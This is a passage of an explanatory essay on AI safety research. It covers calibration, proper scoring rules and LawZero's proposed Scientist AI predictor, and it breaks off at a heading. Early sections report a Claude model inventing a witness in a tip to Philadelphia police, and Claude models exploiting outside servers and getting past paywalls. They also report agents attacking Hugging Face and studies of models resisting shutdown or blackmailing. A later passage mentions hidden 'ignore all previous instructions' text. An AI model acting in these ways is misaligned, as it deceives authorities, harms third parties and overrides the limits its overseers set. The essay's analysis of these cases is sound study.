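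An incident that Anthropic reported in October 2026 is harder to explain with a single cause. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia with a police form for tips. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

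That gap explains why Claude sent the form, but imitation probably explains why it invented a witness. A model asked for an example of what people do on such a page will write what a person might write there, and people who fill in that form say that they saw something. Nothing suggests that Claude gained anything by the invention or was trying to. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, and said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

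The same Anthropic report describes Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting around restrictions to reach data that was available only for a fee. These actions look more like the persistence of the Hugging Face agents, on a much smaller scale. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

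### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that research on AI "scheming" has been repeating the mistakes of research on ape language. In the 1970s, several psychologists believed that they had taught apes to use sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which drew enthusiastic press coverage. Herbert Terrace had hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he went through the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it and that many of Nim's signs were a jumble that he kept up until he got food.

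Critics' first complaint is about the use of anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA. Retellings seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

Their second complaint is that many studies lack a control condition and so can't rule out mundane explanations. If a model wavers between "finish the task" and "allow shutdown", researchers would need to test the same conflict with a harmless subject, such as which of two desserts to recommend, to find out whether shutdown matters. They also object that researchers write elaborate scenarios that leave a model few options besides the bad one. Anthropic acknowledges in the supplementary material to its blackmail study that its scenario closed off other ways to meet the goal.

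Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply beliefs and desires that the experiments haven't established.

These criticisms seriously weaken the blackmail study. They weaken the shutdown research less, where the DeepMind team supplied the missing controls, and barely affect the labelling experiment. They apply only partly to the 2026 incidents. Establishing that agents attacked Hugging Face doesn't require a control condition, and nobody wrote the scenario to provoke an attack. But the agents were doing a hacking exercise with some safeguards deliberately switched off, so the attack is weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary office work.

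The criticism about controls also applies to explanations of why the attack happened. The transcripts come from agents that used the message board. It would be natural to compare these agents with the tens of thousands launched alongside them, and especially to compare agents given possible tasks with agents given impossible ones. If impossible tasks were the cause, agents with possible tasks should rarely have looked for a way to cheat. The published investigation doesn't include that comparison. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 evaluations has a similar weakness, since it doesn't show how many of them gave a model any opportunity to reach the internet.

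Mentalistic language remains a problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes 44 earlier incidents in which agents "deliberately" acted against their users' intentions. There is some support for applying that word to the Hugging Face agents, who called the attack out of scope in their written reasoning before joining it. "Altruism" is harder to justify, because the summaries came from a model that tended to adopt the agents' view of events.

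### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with a dull task, such as sorting invoices, and a notice partway through that the machine is about to stop. The experimenters would then make four changes, separately and in combination, and measure how often the model interferes with being stopped. The explanations predict different results:

| Change | Imitation | Persistence | Instrumental goal | Unclear instructions |
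|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text contains no stories of AI resisting shutdown | Falls | No change | No change | No change |
| No reinforcement learning on long tasks | No change | Falls | May fall, if the model plans less well | No change |
| Another copy will finish the work equally well | No change | No change | Falls | May fall |
| The prompt says that stopping takes priority | Little change | May fall | Falls if instructions outweigh the goal | Disappears |

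Combinations of results would be the most revealing. Suppose a model resists being stopped even when the prompt gives stopping priority, but allows it once it learns that a copy will finish the work. Only the instrumental-goal explanation predicts both results. If the model resists in both cases, imitation or persistence is the more likely cause, and the two changes to training would show which.

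The DeepMind team and its critic already disagree about what it shows if one clear sentence ends all resistance. To settle that, experimenters could train a harmless goal into the model beforehand and give it no task in the prompt. The instruction to stop would then conflict with no other instruction, so any resistance would have to come from the model itself.

Adding documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, using Baines and colleagues' method, would be a cheaper way to vary the stories than training large models from scratch. The experimenters should also describe the shutdown as routine maintenance in half the runs and as permanent replacement in the other half. If only the dramatic wording produced resistance, that would suggest that the model was imitating the stories or had recognised a shutdown test.

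## Calibrated belief as a training aim

Training that rewards results produced the models that resisted shutdown and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Developers could instead train a system to estimate how likely statements are to be true and score it only on those estimates. This requires a precise standard for a good estimate. Calibration, the most familiar standard, is too weak on its own.

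### A calibrated forecaster can be useless

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. The statistician A. P. Dawid set this standard, which is still the usual one, in 1982 (recounted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Language models can do something similar. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model with a calibration error of 2.3 percentage points on a benchmark called DROP. (This error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, taken over groups of answers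 with similar confidence.) The model had given most answers a confidence close to its overall success rate. It gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one only about 59% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right, and from confidence, which is how high the stated probability is. A student who gets 40% of exam questions right, and gives each answer a 40% chance of being right, is inaccurate but calibrated.

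Honesty is harder to separate from calibration. Someone who sincerely overrates their own memory is honest but badly calibrated. A forecaster who knew tomorrow's weather could predict a 30% chance of rain every morning and, if it rained on 30% of days, be calibrated while hiding what they know. Bengio and colleagues therefore define an honest predictor as one whose answers are calibrated, fair and non-strategic, which means that no preference about an answer's effects has shaped it. An honest predictor in this sense can still be wrong.

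### Scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a way of grading forecasts under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the chance of rain is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected score is

$$p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is highest when $q=p$. The Brier score is a penalty, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. A third rule looks just as natural: give the forecaster as many points as the probability they put on what happened. With a 70% chance of rain, the three compare as follows.

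| Stated chance of rain | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected points under the third rule (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.61 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.76 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 100% | Minus infinity | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The third rule rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence, so it isn't proper. Small differences in scoring can therefore determine whether training favours honest or exaggerated forecasts.

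Proper scoring rules also penalise a forecaster who always says "30%". Suppose half the days in that city have a 50% chance of rain and the other half a 10% chance. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of day apart gets an average log score of −0.51, while one who always says "30%" gets −0.61. This is why *RL-ARC* (2026) describes the Brier score as combining accuracy and calibration in one number.

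Pretraining already uses the log score, since log loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed. But it scores the model's predictions of the next token, not its judgments of whether statements are true. If nine in ten pages on some subject repeat a myth, a model that predicts those pages perfectly will give the myth a probability of about 90%.

### What is true and who is asking

Under a scoring rule, the best answer depends on what is true, not on who reads it. LawZero gives the example of asking whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and getting a probability of 0.05. Adding "I believe it will" to the question shouldn't change that probability, unless the asker's belief is evidence about the weather.

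When a system is scored on rater approval, its best answer depends on the rater. Suppose the weak business plan discussed earlier has a 20% chance of making money. A system scored on outcomes does best by answering 20% to everybody, but one scored on approval may do better by answering 60% to the plan's author and 10% to a rival. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this preference. Training on outcomes instead of approval removes this source of sycophancy.

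It removes it only where somebody can establish the outcome, though. For a rainfall record or a mathematical proof this is easy. If the answer key for some other subject comes from people's opinions, the best strategy is to predict the opinions, and the raters are back under another name. (Forecasts that change what they forecast are a separate difficulty.)

### The Bayesian posterior

A scoring rule grades a probability but doesn't provide a method for finding one. Ideally, a system with limited data starts with a distribution over the possibilities, called the prior, and updates it using Bayes' rule. The result is the Bayesian posterior.

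Say that 20% of the compounds a laboratory tests lower blood pressure. A trial comes out positive for 80% of the compounds that work and for 10% of those that don't. After one positive trial,

$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{0.8\times 0.2+0.1\times 0.8}=\frac{0.16}{0.24}\approx 67\%$$

A second, independent positive trial would raise this to 94%, and a negative one would lower it to 31%.

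The compound either works or it doesn't, so the 67% describes what the evidence supports, and more data would change it. If the 20% prior was right, two thirds of the compounds with a positive trial will turn out to work, and no other use of the same evidence has a better expected score under a proper scoring rule. If only 1% of the laboratory's compounds work, a calculation that starts from 20% still gives 67%, but only about 7% of the compounds with a positive trial will work. An inaccurate prior makes the posterior inaccurate, at least until there is enough data to outweigh it.

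Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that approximates the posterior probabilities of a vast range of statements given a fixed dataset. They require a training objective that is zero when every answer matches the posterior and positive otherwise. They regard the posterior as an honest target because the prior and the data alone determine each answer, leaving no separate choice about what to report.

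Nobody can compute such a posterior exactly, since that would mean weighing every possible account of the world against all the data. Bengio and colleagues worry most about confident errors, such as giving a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. They prove that the share of such errors approaches zero as training continues. But the proof assumes most of what one would want to establish, namely that the predictor's answers approach the posterior on the questions people ask.

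### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

In 2023, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the later training made its calibration worse.

Pretraining should produce good calibration because correcting miscalibration is an easy way to reduce log loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% on all of them would reduce its log loss from about 0.70 to 0.67 per question.

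They then tested whether this extends from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They asked a model the same question many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The models had from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and came from several developers. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Models with further training were not reliably calibrated in any style. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that a model can correct its confidence only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, which is hard when a long chain of reasoning comes first.

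Rewarding a model for correct answers also pushes it towards overconfidence. Suppose the evidence favours one answer over another by 60% to 40%. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions is right 52% of the time, while one that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. Training on correctness therefore pushes the model to always give the likelier answer, which raises its measured confidence to 100% even though it is right only 60% of the time.

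Measurements from 2026 mostly agree that the problem persists:

- *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 30 points in every model it evaluated on two years of contest mathematics. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made the overconfidence worse.
- In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on outcomes alone made a small Qwen model more accurate on hard science questions but raised its calibration error from 21.8 to 27.2 points. A reward that also took confidence into account improved accuracy and left the error at 21.9.
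- *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

In tests with five Qwen3 models, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that asking the pretrained model how confident to be in the trained model's answers worked poorly as a way to repair the damage on every dataset. How often the trained model repeated its own answer was a better guide.

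### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame the way the field grades models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A random birthday has a one-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing has an expected score of about 0.003, while admitting ignorance scores 0. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but perhaps less than it gave for a fair answer containing invented facts.

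Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. The model's choice to answer shows only whether its confidence is above the threshold, whereas a proper scoring rule elicits the confidence level itself. However, existing benchmarks could adopt the threshold method with few changes.

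The arithmetic is right, but it is less clear how much of the invention in today's models comes from it, because Kalai and colleagues also show that some invention starts earlier, in pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Such a model may still be well calibrated, correctly spreading its probability over many dates. The software then picks one date, which appears in the output as a fact. A predictor with the same information could return "1 in 365" for each date, and its output would contain no false claims.

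### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept reinforcement learning and changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

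Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding the log score to a reward for correctness, instead of the Brier score, fails in a similar way. An answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate error stated with 0% confidence. This loophole exists because the model chooses the claim on which it is scored, so a predictor that has to assess statements chosen by someone else can't exploit it.

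The experimenters trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: calibration error |
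|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward with Brier score added | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Another run, on mathematics problems, cut calibration error from 26 points under the ordinary reward to 10, with almost the same accuracy. The reward mattered more than the accompanying reasoning about uncertainty, since prompting the ordinary model to reason the same way lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 34 points.

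The pretrained model did very badly here because Damani and colleagues asked it to state its confidence in words, which is a different skill from having well-spread probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the error on the questions it trained on but increased it on unfamiliar ones. Even the best version was off by 21 points on unfamiliar questions, and it sometimes put high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

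Reinforcement learning, then, does not in itself harm calibration. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly attributes the loss of calibration to training signals that reflect only reward, and reports a fix that is itself a form of reinforcement learning.

There is some reason to think the same about dangerous goals. The reward in Damani and colleagues' experiment depends on the answer, the confidence and a fixed key, so the model can gain almost nothing by changing the world, as with any reward for solving equations. Bengio and colleagues make roughly this distinction when they rule out rewards that depend on the effects of a predictor's answers. But Damani and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration and did not look for goals. A fair test would train copies of one model equally long with the two kinds of reward, then compare how they behave when someone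 tries to shut them down.

### Predicting and acting

One model may not be able to both predict and act well. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo models before and after training on human feedback. On nine collections of text, the later versions were worse at predicting the next token, even in conversations with chat assistants, the kind of text they were supposed to produce. Training both versions further on each collection did not close the gap.

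The later models had become good at predicting their own text. When they continued it, they gave their top choice of token an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with less than 70% for the pretrained models. Across 100 answers to the same question, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60, as though the model were filling in an outline.

Li and colleagues think that acting requires an agent to make its own future predictable. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend at noon has to settle on a train and catch it, whereas someone forecasting which trains travellers will take has to give each possible train the right probability. Li and colleagues argue that, with a fixed number of parameters, a model that gets better at either acting or forecasting will get somewhat worse at the other.

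The argument is plausible but not proved, and the models are old. More recent work points partly the other way, by showing that learning to predict can help a model act. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict how a computer would respond to commands. The model's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and it also got better at tasks. In one case it correctly predicted that a mail server would reject a message before reaching the setting the model had planned to change, so the model changed a different one. Li and colleagues claim that learning to act makes a model worse at predicting people in general, which could also be true. They suggest using separate models for acting and predicting, and letting the agent consult the predictor.

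### How well AI forecasts

In 2026, AI forecasts about as well as professionals, which matters because a calibrated predictor would be of limited use if it forecast badly. The forecasting site Metaculus had ten professional forecasters compete with the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

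The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Some of the benchmark's questions include a current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that none of the forecasters tested had beaten the price they were given, after correcting for the number tested. The superforecasters hadn't either, so parity on those questions may mean only that both stay close to the market price.

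These bots are agents built around general language models, not pure predictors. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, Metaculus's survey of developers from an earlier tournament, found that the choice of scaffold makes a much larger difference when everyone uses a leading model. The bots' record therefore shows that machines can forecast at this level, but not whether a system trained only to hold calibrated beliefs would match them.

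A good record is also weak evidence that a forecaster never deliberately skews an answer. Moving one forecast from 50% to 60%, when 50% is right, worsens the expected log score on that question by about 0.02. Averaged over 300 questions, the loss is less than 0.0001 per question, which is too small to detect in a contest of this size.

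## How the Scientist AI is designed to report what is true

A forecasting record doesn't show whether a system occasionally skews an answer, so LawZero wants honesty to come from the training data and the training target. The plan has changed since 2025. In the first version, a "world model" generated theories about how the world works, and an "inference machine" answered questions by averaging over them. The design that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 has one central predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. A second component, the Explainer, generates considerations for the predictor to take into account. A scaffold then releases or withholds the answer.

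### Turning claims into records

The first step is contextualisation, which means rewriting the training text to distinguish verified facts from claims that someone made. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio called this "truthification" because it turns text that may be false into true statements. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². This is false, but it is true that the society made the claim in its list of frequently asked questions in 2025. The rewritten data would contain only the statement that the society made the claim, with its source and date. Whether the Earth is accelerating upward becomes a hidden variable, whose value the data never give directly and the predictor has to infer.

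The data therefore come in two visibly different forms. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven mathematical results are written as facts. Nearly everything else is written as a record of a communication act, which states who said what, where and when. Such a record is true or false even when the text it quotes is neither, as in "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'"

If the internet were flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat, a language model would learn to repeat that claim. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a predictor trained on the rewritten version of that text would learn more about the people who write it, without necessarily treating the claim as more likely to be true.

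The same applies to instructions hidden in a document. If a web page contains an instruction for AI systems to ignore all previous instructions, the predictor receives a record that somebody wrote those words. LawZero expects this to make familiar ways of getting round a model's safeguards much less effective, though it says this needs more study. An attacker who can fake a measurement, or cause the software that sorts the text to misclassify it, could still put a false statement into the factual form.

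The line between the two forms is also less clear than it sounds. Bengio said in the talk that even claims in a scientific paper should count as communication acts. Yet Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of the factual form, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but they are conclusions drawn from a great deal of evidence, not measurements or proofs. If the designers allow well-supported conclusions in factual form, they must use their own judgement to decide part of what the predictor takes as given. If they exclude them, many fields will have hardly any statements in that form.

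Contextualisation doesn't remove the patterns of human scheming from the data. An accurate predictor has to model how liars write in order to predict records of what they wrote. Bengio told an audience that anyone who asks the predictor what somebody would say will get much the same answer as from a language model. The protection comes from asking instead whether something is true, which works only if the predictor has learned to treat the two questions differently.

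### How a claim's truth affects what people write

Most of the data will be communication acts, so training needs some way to teach the predictor about truth. Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a record shows someone making a claim, the explanations considered for the record include the claim being true. Other explanations, such as the person's wish to sell something, can be considered too.

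Suppose there is a 30% probability that a dam is leaking, and then an engineer's report states that it is. If engineers would write such a report 60% of the time when there is a leak and 5% of the time when there isn't, the probability of a leak rises to 84%. If the claim instead appears in an anonymous post, and such posts appear 60% of the time when there is a leak and 50% of the time when there isn't, the probability rises only to 34%. The names and dates attached to each record let the predictor learn this difference in reliability.

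Nobody ever has to tell the predictor whether the dam leaked. Training can compare its predictions with the records alone, because the probability of a record depends on the probability of the fact behind it:

$$P(\text{report})=P(\text{report}\mid\text{leak})\,P(\text{leak})+P(\text{report}\mid\text{no leak})\,P(\text{no leak})$$

If the chance of a leak is 30%, the probability that an engineer reports one is 21.5%. A predictor that put the chance of a leak at 2% would give such a report a probability of only about 6%. If dams like this one really leak 30% of the time, the predictor would underestimate how often reports appear, and training would raise its estimate of the chance of a leak. If the truth of the claim were not among the explanations, the predictor could learn to predict reports from other reports, and nothing in training would require it to estimate whether the dam leaks.

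One fact can also explain many statements. Suppose 20 people in different towns post one morning that they felt an earthquake. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting this for some private reason, the probability that all 20 would do so is $10^{-60}$. If the chance of an earthquake that morning was one in 10,000, and half of the people who feel one post about it, the probability of an earthquake followed by all 20 posts is about $10^{-10}$, so the earthquake is by far the better explanation. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be the better explanation, since the state of the world generally causes people's beliefs and a single fact can account for statements in many places and languages.

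A rumour can also explain many statements at once. Perhaps one person invented the earthquake and the other 19 repeated it. A real earthquake, unlike a rumour, would also show up on seismometers and stop trains. Bengio and colleagues rely on this kind of cross-checking, because facts constrain one another in a way that statements don't. If two people contradict each other, the records of what each said are both still true. But cross-checking needs independent evidence, such as seismometer readings, which many subjects lack.

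### Averaging over explanations

The predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior over all these statements, given the whole rewritten dataset. The prior favours short explanations. In the 2025 version, each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves the theory's initial probability, so a theory that is 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely.

The target averages over explanations instead of picking one, which should make the predictor less prone to overconfidence. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one gives a new chemical process a 60% chance of exploding and the other gives it 2%. The posterior averages these to 31%. An ordinary network might learn either theory, since both would score the same in training, and its answer would give no sign that the other existed.

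Bengio and colleagues also require the predictor to start from random parameters, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people. This is expensive because it gives up training that developers have already paid for.

### The Explainer

The predictor can answer immediately, but its quick answers may not be consistent with one another. The Explainer allows a slower method by proposing intermediate statements that seem relevant to the question. The predictor then assigns each statement a probability, and the system averages over the possibilities.

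For example, someone might ask whether a new compound will lower blood pressure, and the predictor's quick answer might be 30%. The Explainer proposes the statement "the compound survives digestion". The predictor gives this a probability of 70%, and gives the compound a 60% chance of working if it survives and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The average is

$$0.7\times 0.6+0.3\times 0.05\approx 44\%$$

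If the probabilities were consistent, both methods would give the same answer. The gap between 30% and 44% therefore means at least one of the probabilities is wrong, and LawZero wants training to reduce such inconsistencies. In practice the system would average over several sets of proposed statements, because no one could list them all. It can also show the statements to the user as an explanation.

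Language models that reason before answering also produce intermediate text, but they do not have to assign a probability to each step. The Scientist AI does, and these probabilities limit how strongly an argument can support its conclusion. If an argument has five steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is about 59%. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might outline a proof, and the predictor would assess each step.

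Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer, which they call the generator, does not have to be trustworthy. They compare it to an untrusted prover whose work is examined by a limited but reliable checker, and argue that occasional misleading or self-serving arguments don't matter as long as the predictor assesses them neutrally. This is right if the predictor's probabilities are fully consistent, because the average is then the same whichever statements the Explainer proposes. A real predictor will have some inconsistencies, so the choice of statements will affect the answer. An Explainer that kept raising the considerations on which the predictor was too optimistic would push the answer up, even though the predictor had assessed every statement itself.

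### Deciding whether to release an answer

An honest answer can still be dangerous. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether following certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a probability of 55%. Before releasing that number, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to lead to an outcome that the designers have marked as harmful. The estimate is 30%, which is far too high, so the user receives only "noprediction".

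The guardrail compares the risk of releasing the answer with the risk of withholding it. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}$$

The system withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold that the designers choose. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, an answer that raised it to 30% would have a $\Delta$ of 3.7. If the chance were already 29%, perhaps because the recipe is widely available in libraries, an answer that raised it to 30% would have a $\Delta$ of only 0.05, and the system would probably release it.

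In log-odds, doubling a one-in-a-million risk counts about as much as raising a risk from one third to one half. The guardrail is therefore strict about rare disasters. This seems sensible, but it could also block many answers that would almost certainly do no harm.

Refusals can leak information too. If a user submits a hundred recipes, and the system answers "almost certainly won't work" to 99 of them and refuses to answer about the other, the user learns which one to try. Refusing every question on the subject would prevent this, but it would also mean refusing harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but it may not be when a doctor needs to know whether a dose is lethal.

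The designers have to specify what counts as harm, which they can do in ordinary language. The predictor can consider several readings of their words, so an answer that is dangerous on any plausible reading becomes less likely to get through. Bengio thinks society should choose the red lines, preferably democratically.

The same predictor produces both the answer and the guardrail. If the predictor underestimates harm, the guardrail will fail too, so the guardrail depends heavily on how accurate the predictor's confident answers are.

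### Epistemic caution and what is proved

The accuracy property that matters most here is epistemic caution, which means seldom being confident when the evidence does not justify it. Write $Q$ for the predictor's probability and $P_n$ for the posterior probability, given $n$ records. For a chosen margin $\rho$, the predictor fails on a question if

$$Q>1-\frac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ while }\ P_n<1-\rho,\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q<\frac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ while }\ P_n>\rho$$

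The definition covers unjustified confidence that something is false as well as that it is true. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the predictor fails if it gives some harm a probability below 5% when the evidence supports more than 10%. Underestimating a harm is the more worrying failure for a guardrail, because it means treating something as safe when it isn't. The predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every margin, the share of questions on which it fails shrinks towards zero as training continues.

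A predictor that cautiously answered 50% to every question would never fail, but it wouldn't be useful. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require a predictor to approach the posterior and to understand questions as people intend them.

The Scientist AI researchers label their results by how firmly they have established them, and use "theorem" and "proposition" only for what follows strictly from their definitions and requirements.

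| Statement about accuracy | Status |
|---|---|
| Unjustified confidence becomes rare with enough training | Proved, if the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask |
| On statements that can be deduced from the data, the predictor's true, false or unknown verdicts approach the ideal ones | Proved for unlimited data and computation, if the data are informative enough |
| The predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
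| Facts usually explain the records better than talk alone | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| A statement in factual form keeps its ordinary meaning | Assumed, with an informal argument |

The first proof is short. By assumption, gaps of any fixed size between the predictor and the posterior become rare. Every failure involves a gap of more than $\rho/2$, so failures must become rare too.

Even if that assumption holds, the result is about the share of questions the predictor gets right, so it doesn't guarantee the answer to any particular question. A predictor that fails on one question in a million is excellent for ordinary users, but an attacker may search for that question. The predictor is also trained to match the posterior, which depends on the data and can differ from the truth, so extra computation can't make up for poor data.

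Harm is usually uncertain, so a guardrail can seldom rely on proof that something is safe. Bengio's solution is to ask about the probability of harm instead. "The posterior probability of an accident tomorrow is below 5%" is a mathematical statement about the data, so it is either true or false even though the accident itself is uncertain. If the designers know that the predictor is usually within three percentage points of the posterior, they can enforce a 5% limit by accepting only answers below 2%.

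### Moral claims and fields with few verified facts

One objection is that treating the truth of "torture is wrong" as a hidden variable seems to assume that moral claims are true or false, which some philosophers deny. Bengio and colleagues reply that the training data need only record that a certain person said torture is wrong, which everyone can agree on. They add that the predictor is not guaranteed to find the moral truth, if there is one, and that their accuracy results apply only to claims with a definite truth value.

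The reply works for the data, but the predictor also receives questions from users and guardrails. If designers built a guardrail to query whether an action was wrong, the predictor would return a number with no guarantee. They would do better to have it query whether the action would kill someone or break a particular rule. According to LawZero, the predictor can estimate whether an action violates a given moral principle without caring about the principle.

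A more practical worry is that the predictor might rarely encounter the factual form in fields such as history or politics, where almost all the data are communication acts, and so fail to learn how to use it. Bengio and colleagues answer that their requirement about hidden variables makes the predictor estimate the truth of every claim it reads, so it gets practice in every field.

Without verified answers to train on, however, the predictor might learn to treat "this is true" and "respected people say this" as the same, because in a field with no measurements the two could predict the records about equally well. Its answers in factual form would then be well-informed summaries of expert opinion, which would still be useful but aren't what LawZero promises. Bengio and colleagues accept that this part of the case needs testing. They suggest comparing the predictor's answers to pairs of questions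 that differ only in their form, and checking that its answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation.

### Inference that nobody can carry out exactly

Even 100 hidden variables that are each true or false have about $10^{30}$ possible combinations, and the Scientist AI is supposed to handle vastly more, so it can only approximate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues respond that their accuracy results apply in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and that the Explainer reduces the approximation error by concentrating on a few relevant statements. They add that the system should leave a margin for error and abstain when it is very unsure.

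A margin is only as good as the estimate of the error, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring that error to future work. Some errors would also be hard to notice. The 2025 version of the proposal compares the search for good theories to a blind person with only an altimeter trying to find all the world's mountains. They can measure the height wherever they stand, but can never be sure they haven't missed a peak. If the system never considered the only theory that predicts a particular disaster, its estimate of the risk could be low and all its explanations could agree. Giving it every theory that scientists have already proposed would help, but not with a danger that nobody has thought of.

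### Knowledge that a model does not report

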